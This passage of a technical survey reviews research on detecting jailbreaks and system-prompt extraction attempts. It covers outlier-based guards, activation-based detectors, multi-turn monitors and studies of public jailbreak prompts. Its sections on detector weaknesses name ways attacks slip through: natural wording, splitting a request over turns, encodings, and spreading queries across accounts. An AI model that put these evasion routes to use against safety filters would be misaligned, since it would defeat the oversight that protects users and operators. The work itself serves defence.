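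On WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or was written in the style of an attack. A harmless request inside a jailbreak template therefore counted as harmful, and flagging it improved the score. This rule suits a detector of unusual prompts, but an operator would count the flag as a false alarm.

### A guard that trains on what it flags

Yang and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance for a narrower purpose. Their guard, AdaptiveGuard, classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, then separately checks whether the prompt is unlike anything in its training data. An unfamiliar prompt triggers a small update that teaches the guard to block that kind of attack. They developed it with Transurban, a toll road company with a customer service chatbot.

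The guard is a version of GPT-2 trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language. It calculates the average internal representation of each class and measures a new prompt's distance to both:

d(x) = min(D_safe(x), D_unsafe(x))

The threshold is the 99th percentile of this distance on the training data. A prompt above the threshold is far from both ordinary safe and ordinary unsafe prompts.

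AdaptiveGuard learns from more than acceptable prompts. It treats plainly worded harmful requests as normal, and its training also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to teach it to separate them from plain language. The ten attack types in the test were nominally new, but the guard had already been trained on many other attacks.

The distance check had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8% on 1,050 jailbreak prompts and 954 plain ones. That works out to about 33 false alarms among the plain prompts, or 3.5%. This is more than three times the rate of about 1% that the threshold should have given, even though the prompts came from the same collection. Length may explain part of the result, because the researchers kept only training prompts shorter than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are far longer.

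The updates use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For each attack type, the researchers trained the guard on one flagged prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% on plain prompts.

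Yang and colleagues updated the guard only with prompts that it had correctly flagged as jailbreaks, so their experiment leaves out the hardest part of learning from live traffic, which is separating real jailbreaks from false alarms. In use, the guard would also flag unusual harmless prompts, probably far more of them than attacks. Unless someone checked the flagged prompts first, the guard's fast updates would soon teach it to block the harmless ones too.

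### When harmless prompts come from a new source

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests how these detectors handle a change in harmless inputs. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, but the detection problem is the same. The researchers began with the evaluation used for JailDAM, an earlier detector. That evaluation trains a detector on 414 harmless examples from one collection, then tests it on the rest of that collection and on three sets of attacks.

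In this test, simple distances worked well, and three of the four results were better than that of JailDAM, a more elaborate method with an AUC of 0.955. With the internal activity of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.994 and the distance to the three nearest neighbours had 0.964. With embeddings from FLAVA, a general encoder for text and images, the values were 0.977 and 0.887.

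The researchers suspected that the test was too easy and checked this with JailDAM. That detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on harmless examples, the autoencoder should reconstruct similar examples well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector flags inputs with a large reconstruction error. They added two new kinds of harmless input, questions about medical images and plain text instructions, and left the trained detector unchanged.

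| Harmless test examples | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Two new sources added | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but many of its alarms were now false. Precision fell partly because the test had more harmless examples. The AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless examples to attacks, so its fall is better evidence of a real weakness. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless examples, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical questions, so by this measure medical questions were on average more suspicious than attacks.

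The plain text instructions had low errors, so a new source doesn't always lead to high ones. The experiment also tested JailDAM rather than the simple distances that had done so well, and those might have performed better or worse. But any score based only on distance from familiar prompts has the same basic weakness.

An unusual prompt is not necessarily malicious. Suppose that questions about X-rays and a certain role-play template each appear in one ordinary prompt in 100,000, but that among attackers' prompts, the questions appear in one in 10 million and the template in one in 20. A model of ordinary prompts has no basis for treating the two differently, because both are equally rare in ordinary use. Yet the template is 5,000 times more common among attackers than among ordinary users, while the X-ray questions are 100 times less common. To use that difference, a detector needs some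 information about what attackers write.

### Adding examples of attacks

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* therefore proposes to measure a prompt's distance to attacks as well. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is

s(z) = dₖ(z, harmless) − dₖ(z, attacks)

with k set to 50. A medical question is far from both groups, so the two distances largely cancel out. A prompt near known attacks and far from ordinary prompts gets a high score. Qiu and Li's prototypes use the same kind of difference.

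On a new benchmark with several harmless sources and one held-out type of attack, JailDAM had an AUC of 0.79. Adding a second autoencoder, trained on attacks, raised this to 0.92. The Mahalanobis version of the new method reached 0.986 using LLaVA's internal activity. At its threshold, it caught 97% of attacks but also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. The nearest-neighbour version caught 94% of attacks and flagged 10% of harmless prompts.

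These gains sacrifice the main advantage of learning only ordinary prompts, because the operator again needs a collection of attacks, 1,000 in this case, and the detector may again miss attacks unlike those in it. Both versions failed on a set of gradual multi-turn attacks until the researchers added 5 to 10 examples of them. The method also needs access to the protected model's internal activity. Standard classifiers trained on FLAVA's embeddings instead reached an AUC of only about 0.6.

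Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, adds a different kind of information, the model's response. The method puts the prompt's embedding P and the response's embedding R end to end to form one longer embedding Z. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to examples of an unwanted category and another to examples outside it, then compares them:

Λ(Z) = log(p₊(Z) / p₋(Z))

A positive value means that the prompt and response fit the unwanted category better than the ordinary one. The operator only has to name the unwanted category, such as "harmful or illegal", and a language model writes 200 examples of each kind. This detector, too, therefore learns what is unwanted as well as what is ordinary.

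A response can clarify an ambiguous prompt. Tint mentions a question about killing a "child", which can mean a process in a computer's operating system, and the answer makes the meaning obvious. On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, against 0.871 for COOD, an earlier method that uses only the prompt. The figures for COOD may be unreliable, because its reported false positive rate of 7.8% at 95% recall implies an AUC of at least 0.88, but its reported AUC is 0.821.

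Responses may also make harmful prompts easy to recognise because some are refusals, which are a strong sign that the prompt was harmful. But flagging a prompt the model has already refused prevents nothing, so detection matters when the model complies. PROOD checks the first 20 tokens of a response and by default treats the prompt as ordinary if it hasn't reached a decision by then, so a harmful answer with a long, bland opening could pass.

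### Harmful questions in ordinary form

A detector that learns only ordinary prompts should do worst on harmful questions that resemble ordinary ones in wording, length and subject, because the closer the resemblance, the lower the outlier score.

Several results from Ganguly and colleagues support this prediction. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails, 0.23 on XSTest and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, which means that a random harmful prompt scored as less unusual than a random harmless one about three times out of four. These sets consist largely of short, direct requests, which may lie closer to the average than the varied harmless prompts do. Flagging the least unusual prompts instead would help on these four sets, but an operator would need examples of attacks to know that. It would also hurt on toxic comments and hate speech, where Mahalanobis distance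 had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.73.

T3 did better, but its results varied between benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest, which contains plain questions that resemble harmless ones. It did much better on AdvBench, which may be partly because the 520 instructions in that benchmark resemble one another, and two of the four features respond to such clusters.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on 46 prompts from HILL, an attack whose prompts resemble a student's questions. T3 had an AUC of 0.98 and apparently missed only two of the 46. This is surprisingly good for prompts meant to look ordinary, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%. The harmless prompts all came from Dolly, so T3 may have recognised the student format rather than the harmful intent. Including harmless questions from real students would have shown which it recognised.

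The other studies provide less evidence about the prediction. AdaptiveGuard's distance check is designed to treat plain harmful requests as familiar and leave them to its safe-or-unsafe classifier. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* includes harmless and harmful questions from XSTest in its benchmark, but its main results combine them with other material. It also pairs harmless and harmful prompts that have almost the same meaning, but only to choose which layer of the model to read. Computing a separate outlier score for each prompt in such pairs would test the prediction properly.

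## Experiments that separate a request from its framing or follow a conversation

A prompt's embedding reflects both the request and its framing. The embedding may store the two in different parts of the vector, but cosine similarity combines them into one number. A high similarity to a known attack can therefore come from a harmful request, a familiar template or both.

Some researchers try to separate the request from its framing, either by having a language model state the request or by reading the internal activity of the model they want to protect. Others compare messages across a conversation, because some requests are spread over several prompts.

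### Stating the request in words

A language model could restate the core question without the template, and a filter could then check the restatement. In the toy model, this would raise the similarity to a matching entry in a bank of harmful questions from 0.04 to 1. The intent version of SelfDefend caught split requests as often as it caught templates, which is some evidence that restating the request helps.

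The approach depends on recovering the right question. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ObjexMT* on 2,817 multi-turn jailbreak conversations. A model read each whole conversation, wrote one sentence stating the attacker's objective, and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 then rated from 0 to 1 how similar that sentence was to the objective recorded in the dataset, so the score is a language model's judgement rather than a cosine between embeddings.

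The researchers counted answers as correct using a rating cut-off of 0.66, which agreed best with two experts' labels on 300 examples. At that cut-off, the experts accepted 82.4% of the answers counted as correct, and 97.0% of the answers they accepted were counted as correct. If these rates held for the whole benchmark, the true accuracies would be about 0.824 / 0.970, or 85%, of the reported ones. This correction is rough because the 300 examples weren't a simple random sample.

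| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Wrong at confidence of 0.90 or more | Wrong at confidence of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 61.2% | 0.259 | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 0.206 | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 59.9% | 0.279 | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 0.362 | 41.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 0.384 | 37.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 0.417 | 47.7% | 39.7% |

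GPT-4.1 was both one of the models tested and the judge, but it ranked second to last, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers computed the calibration error by sorting a model's answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If Qwen3 was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 0.89 (0.474 + 0.417), although fewer than half of its answers were right.

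An operator could still use confidence to decide which conversations to send to a person, provided that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by accepting answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaging the error rate among the accepted answers over all the steps. If confidence were uninformative, this average would be about the same as the overall error rate. Ranking by confidence helped a lot for Claude Sonnet 4, whose average was 0.242 against an overall error rate of 0.397, but very little for Qwen3, whose average was 0.472 against 0.526.

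Accuracy depended even more on the conversations than on the model. The six models averaged 80.9% on attacks written by people, 57.0% on a mixed collection, and 24.3% on attacks that a program generated by expanding single harmful requests into conversations. Some of the low scores may come from generated conversations that strayed from the original request, because a model could describe such a conversation correctly and still fail to match the recorded objective. Short conversations were also harder than long ones, although differences between the three sources may explain part of that.

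The benchmark is stricter than a filter needs to be in one way, because a filter only has to recognise that the objective is harmful. An answer with a wrong detail might still lead to the right decision. It is also more lenient in one way, because the models were given the task of finding an attacker's goal. A filter has to process ordinary conversations too, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would attribute a harmful goal to a harmless user.

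### Learning separate vectors for goal and framing

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can access these activations, but a customer who uses it over the internet cannot.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. They needed pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings, and pairs with the same framing but different goals. For example, the apple tree question has the same goal whether it appears in a captain's story or a school lesson. The apple tree question and a question about the price of bread share a framing when both appear in the captain's story. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write such variants of harmful and harmless prompts. With plain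 requests added, the collection has 6,269 prompts, which yield 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

Training brings the goal vectors of a same-goal pair together and moves those of prompts with different goals apart. For one pair, the loss to minimise is

ℓ = −log( exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) )

where s is the similarity within the pair, each sⱼ is the similarity to a prompt with a different goal, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply differences count. Take τ = 0.1 and a single other prompt. If s is 0.8 and the other similarity is also 0.8, the loss is 0.69. If the other similarity falls to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.13. The framing vectors have a loss of the same form.

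The training objective has two other terms. One penalises goal and framing vectors that point in similar directions. The other requires that a decoder can rebuild the original activations from the two vectors, which stops the network from discarding useful information. Farzam and colleagues keep the first penalty moderate because, they argue, a fluent prompt needs a framing that suits its goal, so the two can't be fully independent.

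The separation is partial. In Llama-3-8B, differences in goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vectors and 18% in the framing vectors. Differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vectors and 18% in the goal vectors. The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because sorting data into many groups explains some variation by chance. The collection seems to have 983 goals, and sorting 6,269 random vectors into 983 groups would explain about 982 / 6,268, or 16%, of their variation.

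### Flagging unusual framing

FrameShield, the detector built on these vectors, uses only the framing. It finds the directions in which the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts vary most, and ignores those that together account for 80% of the variation. It then measures how far a new prompt's framing vector is from the harmless average in the remaining directions, scaled by the usual spread in each.

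Suppose that framing vectors have four directions with variances of 10, 6, 3 and 1. The first two account for 16 / 20, or 80%, so FrameShield ignores them. If y₃ and y₄ are a prompt's departures from the average in the other two, its score is

s = y₃²/3 + y₄²/1

A prompt that departs by 3 in the fourth direction alone scores 9. If the data were bell-shaped, 95% of ordinary prompts would score below about 6, so FrameShield would flag this prompt. A prompt that departs by 9 in the first direction alone scores 0, whereas Mahalanobis distance would count both departures.

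JBShield, a detector that predates FrameShield, flags a prompt if the model's activations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its accuracy ranged from 59% to 75% across eight language models, while FrameShield's ranged from 74% to 94% when it used a layer chosen for good separation. A simpler version of FrameShield that always used the last layer was more accurate than JBShield on seven of the eight models.

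The exception was Llama 2, on which the simpler version had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.70. The other results suggest that about half the test prompts were jailbreaks. In that case, the recall r and the false positive rate f satisfy

(r + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.58

2r / (1 + r + f) = 0.70

The solution is a recall of r ≈ 0.98 and a false positive rate of f ≈ 0.82. The detector therefore caught nearly every jailbreak but also flagged about four-fifths of the harmless prompts, although its threshold was meant to flag only 5%. On Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives a recall of about 68% and a false positive rate of about 4%, close to the target. An operator would therefore have to check the false positive rate separately for each protected model.

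A second comparison makes FrameShield look better than the evidence supports. On jailbreaks written by another language model, the paper reports 96% accuracy for FrameShield on Llama-3-8B and 60% for Llama Guard. But Llama Guard's F1 score of 0.75 is exactly what a detector gets if every test prompt is a jailbreak and it catches 60% of them (2 × 0.60 / 1.60). By contrast, FrameShield's accuracy of 0.96 and F1 of 0.86 can occur together only if fewer than a fifth of the test prompts were jailbreaks. On such a test, a detector that flagged nothing would be more than 80% accurate.

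Like other outlier detectors, FrameShield would flag harmless questions in unusual framings and pass harmful ones in ordinary framings, so it also needs a check on the goal.

### Classifying harm and wrapping together

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, a study by Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), classifies both at once. The researchers first asked whether different kinds of text are linearly separable in a model's activations, which means that a flat boundary can divide them. A boundary is a set of weights w and a number b, and the sign of

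w · h + b

decides on which side of it an activation vector h falls.

In one test, the researchers gave models the same questions with and without a sentence telling them to reason step by step, so only the framing differed. Although the sentence was only 15 tokens long, a flat boundary separated the two versions almost perfectly in the deeper layers. Such results need many examples, because a flat boundary can separate any small set of points into any two groups in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers therefore excluded subjects with fewer than 4,000 texts from a related test on scientific abstracts.

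They then trained a classifier on WildJailbreak, the public collection of plain and wrapped prompts that Qiu and Li also used. The classifier assigns each prompt to one of four classes:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Allow | Block |
| Wrapped | Allow | Block |

The classifier reads the final-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B just before the model writes its first token, so the operator needs access to the model but doesn't have to run a second large one. It is a six-layer neural network, whereas the earlier tests used flat boundaries, and it has 13.9 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard 3.

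The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.981. It chose the correct one of four classes for 94.1% of the prompts according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 96.7%. The F1 score, averaged equally across the classes, was only 0.877, so the classifier did worse on at least one class than the overall accuracy suggests. It probably did worst on wrapped harmless prompts. The WildJailbreak test set has only 210 of them, compared with 2,000 wrapped harmful ones, so errors on them barely affect overall accuracy.

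Used as a filter, the classifier cut harmful responses by more than half compared with relying on Llama's own refusals. It blocked hardly any direct harmless requests but noticeably more wrapped ones. Saglam and colleagues explain that wrapped harmful and wrapped harmless prompts overlap in the model's activations because jailbreaks imitate harmless stories and hypothetical cases.

It isn't clear how much of this performance comes from access to the activations. Qiu and Li's detector did about as well on WildJailbreak without that access, but much worse on attacks from a different collection. Apart from a refusal test on direct harmful requests, Saglam and colleagues trained and tested their four-class classifier only on WildJailbreak, so it could also lose accuracy on attacks from other collections.

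### Comparing a prompt's profile across layers

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. RTV builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses.

The detector estimates this direction at a layer by subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, or the reverse. It then calculates the cosine between the direction and a new prompt's activations at the last five tokens in three layers of Llama-3-8B, which gives 15 numbers. In the researchers' tests, these numbers mostly had one sign for ordinary harmless prompts and the other for openly harmful prompts, but were near zero for a strong jailbreak.

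To measure this, RTV uses 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to estimate the average profile and covariance of each group. As in AdaptiveGuard, a prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group. RTV flags any prompt whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the 200 reference prompts' scores. A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has 120 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 examples, so RTV uses a standard method that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

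An openly harmful request is close to the harmful group, so RTV passes it by design and relies on the model to refuse.

In the main test, RTV had an AUC of 0.995 on 164 attack prompts designed to get past JBShield. It caught all of them at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at a 1% rate. Another test used nine standard attacks, with 50 prompts for each. The table gives recall for six of them.

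| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (garbled endings) | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN (readable templates) | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR (natural prompts by another language model) | 58% | 77% |
| DrAttack (divided requests) | 100% | 97% |
| Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Base64 | 100% | 97% |

JBShield had the advantage of using 30 examples of each attack and being set up in advance for the attack being tested, whereas RTV used the same reference prompts and threshold throughout. Both detectors did worst on PAIR, whose naturally worded prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. The PAIR test used 50 prompts, so RTV's true recall on PAIR could be from about 44% to 72%.

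RTV's perfect results on Zulu and Base64 may come from detecting an unfamiliar language or format rather than an attack, because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday English instructions. Testing RTV on harmless questions in Zulu would show which it detected. The test also lacked harmless role-play and long pasted documents, which could have profiles unlike those of short instructions.

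Derya and Sunar also tested attackers who knew every detail of RTV. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. These results are encouraging, but the test covered one kind of attack on one model, and researchers have previously defeated Mahalanobis detectors that use raw activations.

### Following similarity from turn to turn

All of these activation-based detectors were tested on single prompts. An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation, and a filter that checks each message separately may find nothing to block.

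*Break Me If You Can*, by Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor that follows the whole conversation. It needs only the text and a small sentence encoder. In advance, the operator averages the embeddings of many harmful prompts. At each turn, the monitor joins the user's message to the model's reply, embeds the result, and calculates its cosine similarity to this average. It tracks the highest similarity so far, the mean over all turns, and the change since the previous turn. If any of these crosses its threshold, the monitor flags the conversation.

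Suppose five turns have similarities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.50. The highest is 0.50, the mean is 0.28, and the largest jump is 0.25, between the third and fourth turns. With respective thresholds of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, only the jump would trigger an alarm. The researchers set the thresholds using ordinary conversations to keep false positives at or below 5%.

In their own test, on one attack against one model, the monitor detected 76% of attack conversations at a false positive rate of 5%.

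A single average embedding of harmful prompts is an imprecise reference because it covers many unrelated subjects. If it were the average of ten subjects at right angles to one another, a prompt exactly on one of them would have a similarity of only 1/√10, or 0.32, to the average. Conversations can also approach a harmful subject for good reasons, as when a novelist begins with a detective's childhood and reaches the murder an hour later.

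The monitor works best if each turn is closer to the harmful average than the last, but a divided request need not follow that pattern. Suppose that four turns each contain one part of a request, and that their embeddings a₁ to a₄ are at right angles. The embedding of the complete request is

q = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 2

Suppose a complete request has a similarity of 0.6 to the harmful average and is split across two turns that contribute equally. Each turn then has a similarity of only 0.3, so the maximum and the mean are both 0.3, and the change between turns is zero. None of these measures reflects the similarity of the complete request, because the harmful meaning lies in the combination of the turns.

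In this model, embedding the four turns together would bring the similarity back to 0.6. However, the rest of the conversation dilutes the combined embedding, just as a template dilutes a question. With 12 more turns of equal length, all unrelated to the four parts, to one another and to the harmful average, the similarity falls to 0.3 again. To avoid this dilution, the monitor would have to find the four relevant turns first, which is close to the task of stating the hidden objective in *ObjexMT*.

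### Comparing a user's queries with one another

A service can also compare each new message with the same user's earlier ones. Someone testing a model's limits often sends many versions of the same request, and the repetition may be detectable even if no single version resembles anything harmful. Li and colleagues suggested watching for this but didn't test it.

AdvGuard, a detector from October 2026, applies the idea to a related problem. Some attackers use repeated questions to try to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which is designed to run in front of any model. It reads only the user's queries and a session identifier, and has no access to the system prompt, the responses or the model's activations.

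A classifier first checks each query by itself and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then adds each remaining query to a graph:

1. It embeds the query with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder mentioned earlier.
2. It finds the most similar earlier query in the session.
3. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, it links the two and records the similarity as the strength of the link.
4. If a group of linked queries accumulates unusually high similarity, it passes the group to a second classifier, which decides whether to block.

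Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and someone asks about pruning an apple tree, rephrases the question, asks about the price of bread, and then asks two more questions about the tree. The second query has a similarity of 0.85 to the first, the fourth has 0.82 to the second, and the fifth has 0.90 to the fourth. The four tree questions form one group with three links and a total strength of 2.57, and the bread question is left out. Because AdvGuard searches all the stored queries, unrelated messages don't break up the group. A monitor that compares only consecutive turns would miss the link between the second and fourth queries.

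This example is innocent, so repetition alone can't justify a block. The second classifier therefore examines how strong the links are and how they are arranged. Each new query adds at most one link, so a group of five queries always has four links, but their arrangement can vary. The links form a star if every later query resembles the first, and a chain if each query most resembles the one just before it.

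AdvGuard compares such shapes by turning each link into a point and connecting two points if their links share a query. The star's four links all share the first query, which gives six connections, while the chain's four links give only three. A graph neural network, which combines information from connected points, then classifies the resulting graph. It learns from examples which patterns are typical of extraction and which are typical of ordinary rewriting.

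Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on four families of extraction attack mixed with five kinds of harmless traffic. Recall was between 91% and 100%, with false positive rates of at most 3.4%. In a separate test, they held out one attack family at a time from training. Average recall on the held-out family was 99.98%, with no false positives. That recall is higher than the lowest results on mixed traffic, so the held-out test was probably easier. AdvGuard took an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

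These results may not carry over to jailbreaks in general, which AdvGuard isn't designed to detect. Many automated jailbreak attacks send a series of related prompts, so the signal could be useful there. But an attacker who already has a working prompt needs to send it only once, which leaves no group of related queries to detect. The evaluation also assumes that all of an attacker's queries arrive in one session. An attacker who spreads them over several accounts would look like several users, each asking only a few unremarkable questions.

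## Observations of public jailbreak prompts and filters in use

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts for ChatGPT and other chatbots that people had openly shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, relying mostly on users' tags. The data became JailbreakHub, one of the test sets Galinkin and Sablotny later used.

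The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, the same length as the prompt in the toy model. This was 1.5 times the average for regular prompts, which was therefore about 370 tokens. Length is a poor filter because the gap is small enough that many regular prompts are longer than many jailbreaks.

Many of the jailbreak prompts were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them into 131 groups by the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. About 120 of these groups had fewer than nine prompts, and on average they appeared on two sources over 42 days. The larger groups appeared on seven sources over 208 days. A bank of known attacks suits the larger groups, because one stored copy can match new variants for months. A small group may disappear before anyone adds it to the bank. Some prompts also stay private for a long time. One group took 142 days to spread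 from Discord to Reddit, and its users had asked others not to post the prompts publicly.

### Jailbreak templates beside ordinary role-play

Shen and colleagues embedded the prompts with the small encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and reduced each embedding from 384 numbers to two to map them. Most jailbreak prompts lay close to regular prompts about games, players and stories. The researchers read those regular prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a character, as jailbreak templates often do. They concluded that this closeness makes it difficult to detect jailbreak prompts by meaning.

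A jailbreak template makes a prompt less similar to its core question, but it may also make the prompt more similar to ordinary role-play. When it does, even filters that look for templates have trouble. A filter that compares prompts with a bank of known attacks flags harmless role-play along with the attacks, while a detector that has learned ordinary prompts, including role-play, lets the template through.

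A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one type of prompt. If 5% of a service's harmless prompts are role-play, and a filter blocks 40% of those but no other harmless prompts, its overall false positive rate is only 2%.

The map is weak evidence of how well a filter would work. Reducing 384 numbers to two discards most of the information, so groups that overlap on the map may still be separable in the full embeddings. Qiu and Li's detector, for example, separated harmful from harmless prompts in WildJailbreak almost perfectly, even though all the prompts were written like attacks. The encoder was also a poor choice for long prompts. Hara and colleagues found that its averages lost more information than those of the model it was built from. If the encoder's input limit is 256 tokens, as it is for the related all-MiniLM-L6-v2, it processed less than half of an average jailbreak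 prompt.

The regular prompts may not have been typical either. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that these prompts came from forums devoted mostly to role-play and invented worlds. Everyday chatbot questions would probably include fewer close neighbours of a jailbreak template.

Piet and colleagues also checked the jailbreak labels on 2,674 JailbreakHub entries, more than the original 1,405, probably because the same prompt can appear on several sites or dates. Only 938 entries, or 35%, met their definition of a jailbreak, which requires a template that works with any harmful question. The rest included role-play written for a single purpose, harmful requests without a template, and harmless or borderline prompts. Shen and colleagues had asked three people to label a sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. Both results can be right because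 Piet and colleagues used a narrower definition.

Only 72 of the 938 entries contained a harmful question, so the map mostly shows templates without one. The missing questions probably have little effect on the templates' positions, since adding a 20-token question to a 535-token template hardly changes its embedding.

A detector's results can depend heavily on which harmless prompts it is tested on. In Galinkin and Sablotny's test, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 51% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub. Piet and colleagues took their harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and adjusted the threshold until Prompt Guard flagged only 1% of them. At that threshold, Prompt Guard still caught 87% of the attacks. The new threshold explains part of the improvement, but JailbreakHub's harmless prompts were probably also much harder to tell from attacks than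 WildChat's.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on a broad set of measures of complexity rather than meaning, and found no significant difference. The largest gaps were between datasets from the same user population. A detector that relies on complexity could therefore learn to recognise which dataset a conversation came from instead of whether it is an attack.

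WildChat also gives a rough idea of how rare jailbreaks are. Piet and colleagues generated a response to each of about 19,700 WildChat prompts and read the 1,200 prompts whose responses a moderation tool had flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or about one in 365 prompts. The true share may be higher, because they didn't read prompts that produced harmless responses. The share may be lower on commercial services, since anonymous public chatbots tend to attract more attempts.

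### Searching chat logs for new attacks

Similarity can also help people find attacks after they happen, when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check but doesn't block a user. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for this purpose, which covers WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million conversations.

An analyst filters the logs, for example by keeping only conversations with content that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. The tool then embeds the user's side of each conversation with all-mpnet-base-v2 and places it on a map with 666 jailbreak prompts from earlier research. When the analyst opens a conversation, the tool shows each message's highest cosine similarity to those 666 prompts and lists the five closest. The analyst can also see which words and passages the message shares with these prompts.

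In one case study, a safety researcher narrowed LMSYS-Chat-1M to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. Two clusters of apparently successful attacks lay apart from the reported jailbreak prompts. In one region, 25 of 28 conversations contained a flagged response. The researcher read an example, decided it belonged to a different class from the reported prompts, and wanted to add it to the collection.

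A filter that blocked only close matches to the 666 prompts might have missed this cluster. The researcher found it through the moderation flags and the map, and comparing it with known prompts then helped show that it was new. Low similarity to known prompts can therefore be useful when another signal already suggests harm.

In the second case study, a researcher searched WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content. In one conversation, three messages had the same similarity to the reported prompts, which suggested that the user had resent the same text. The closest reported prompts shared many keywords with this text but no long passage. An embedding can match this kind of variant when a search for identical text fails.

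Eight of the nine experts who tried the tool found it easy to identify jailbreak prompts with it. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the experts missed, or compare the tool with a simpler search. The label "successful" is also loose, because it requires only one flagged response. For long conversations, the map may reflect only the opening messages, because it joins all of a user's messages into one text and all-mpnet-base-v2 has an input limit of 384 tokens.

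### How detectors age

New jailbreak templates replace old ones, so a detector that works well in spring may miss more attacks by winter. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that drew ten prompts for each day from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the templates that worked. The simulation was more likely to pick templates that were popular or quickly gaining votes. Almost every template received a different harmful question so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising questions.

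A detector made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of attacks at first. Nine months later it missed 5.5%.

Weekly retraining largely solved the problem. Each week, the detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers used those classifications as labels for the next round of training. Over the whole period, this raised recall from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Human labels for every prompt gave the same recall. The detector's own labels were less reliable when the researchers started with only one week of human labels, with recall of 97.3% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% with human labels throughout.

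The detector closest to an embedding filter is a small classifier trained on the output of an unchanged language model. None of the detectors compares prompts by cosine similarity. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, whole model trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
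| TinyLlama, whole model trained | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
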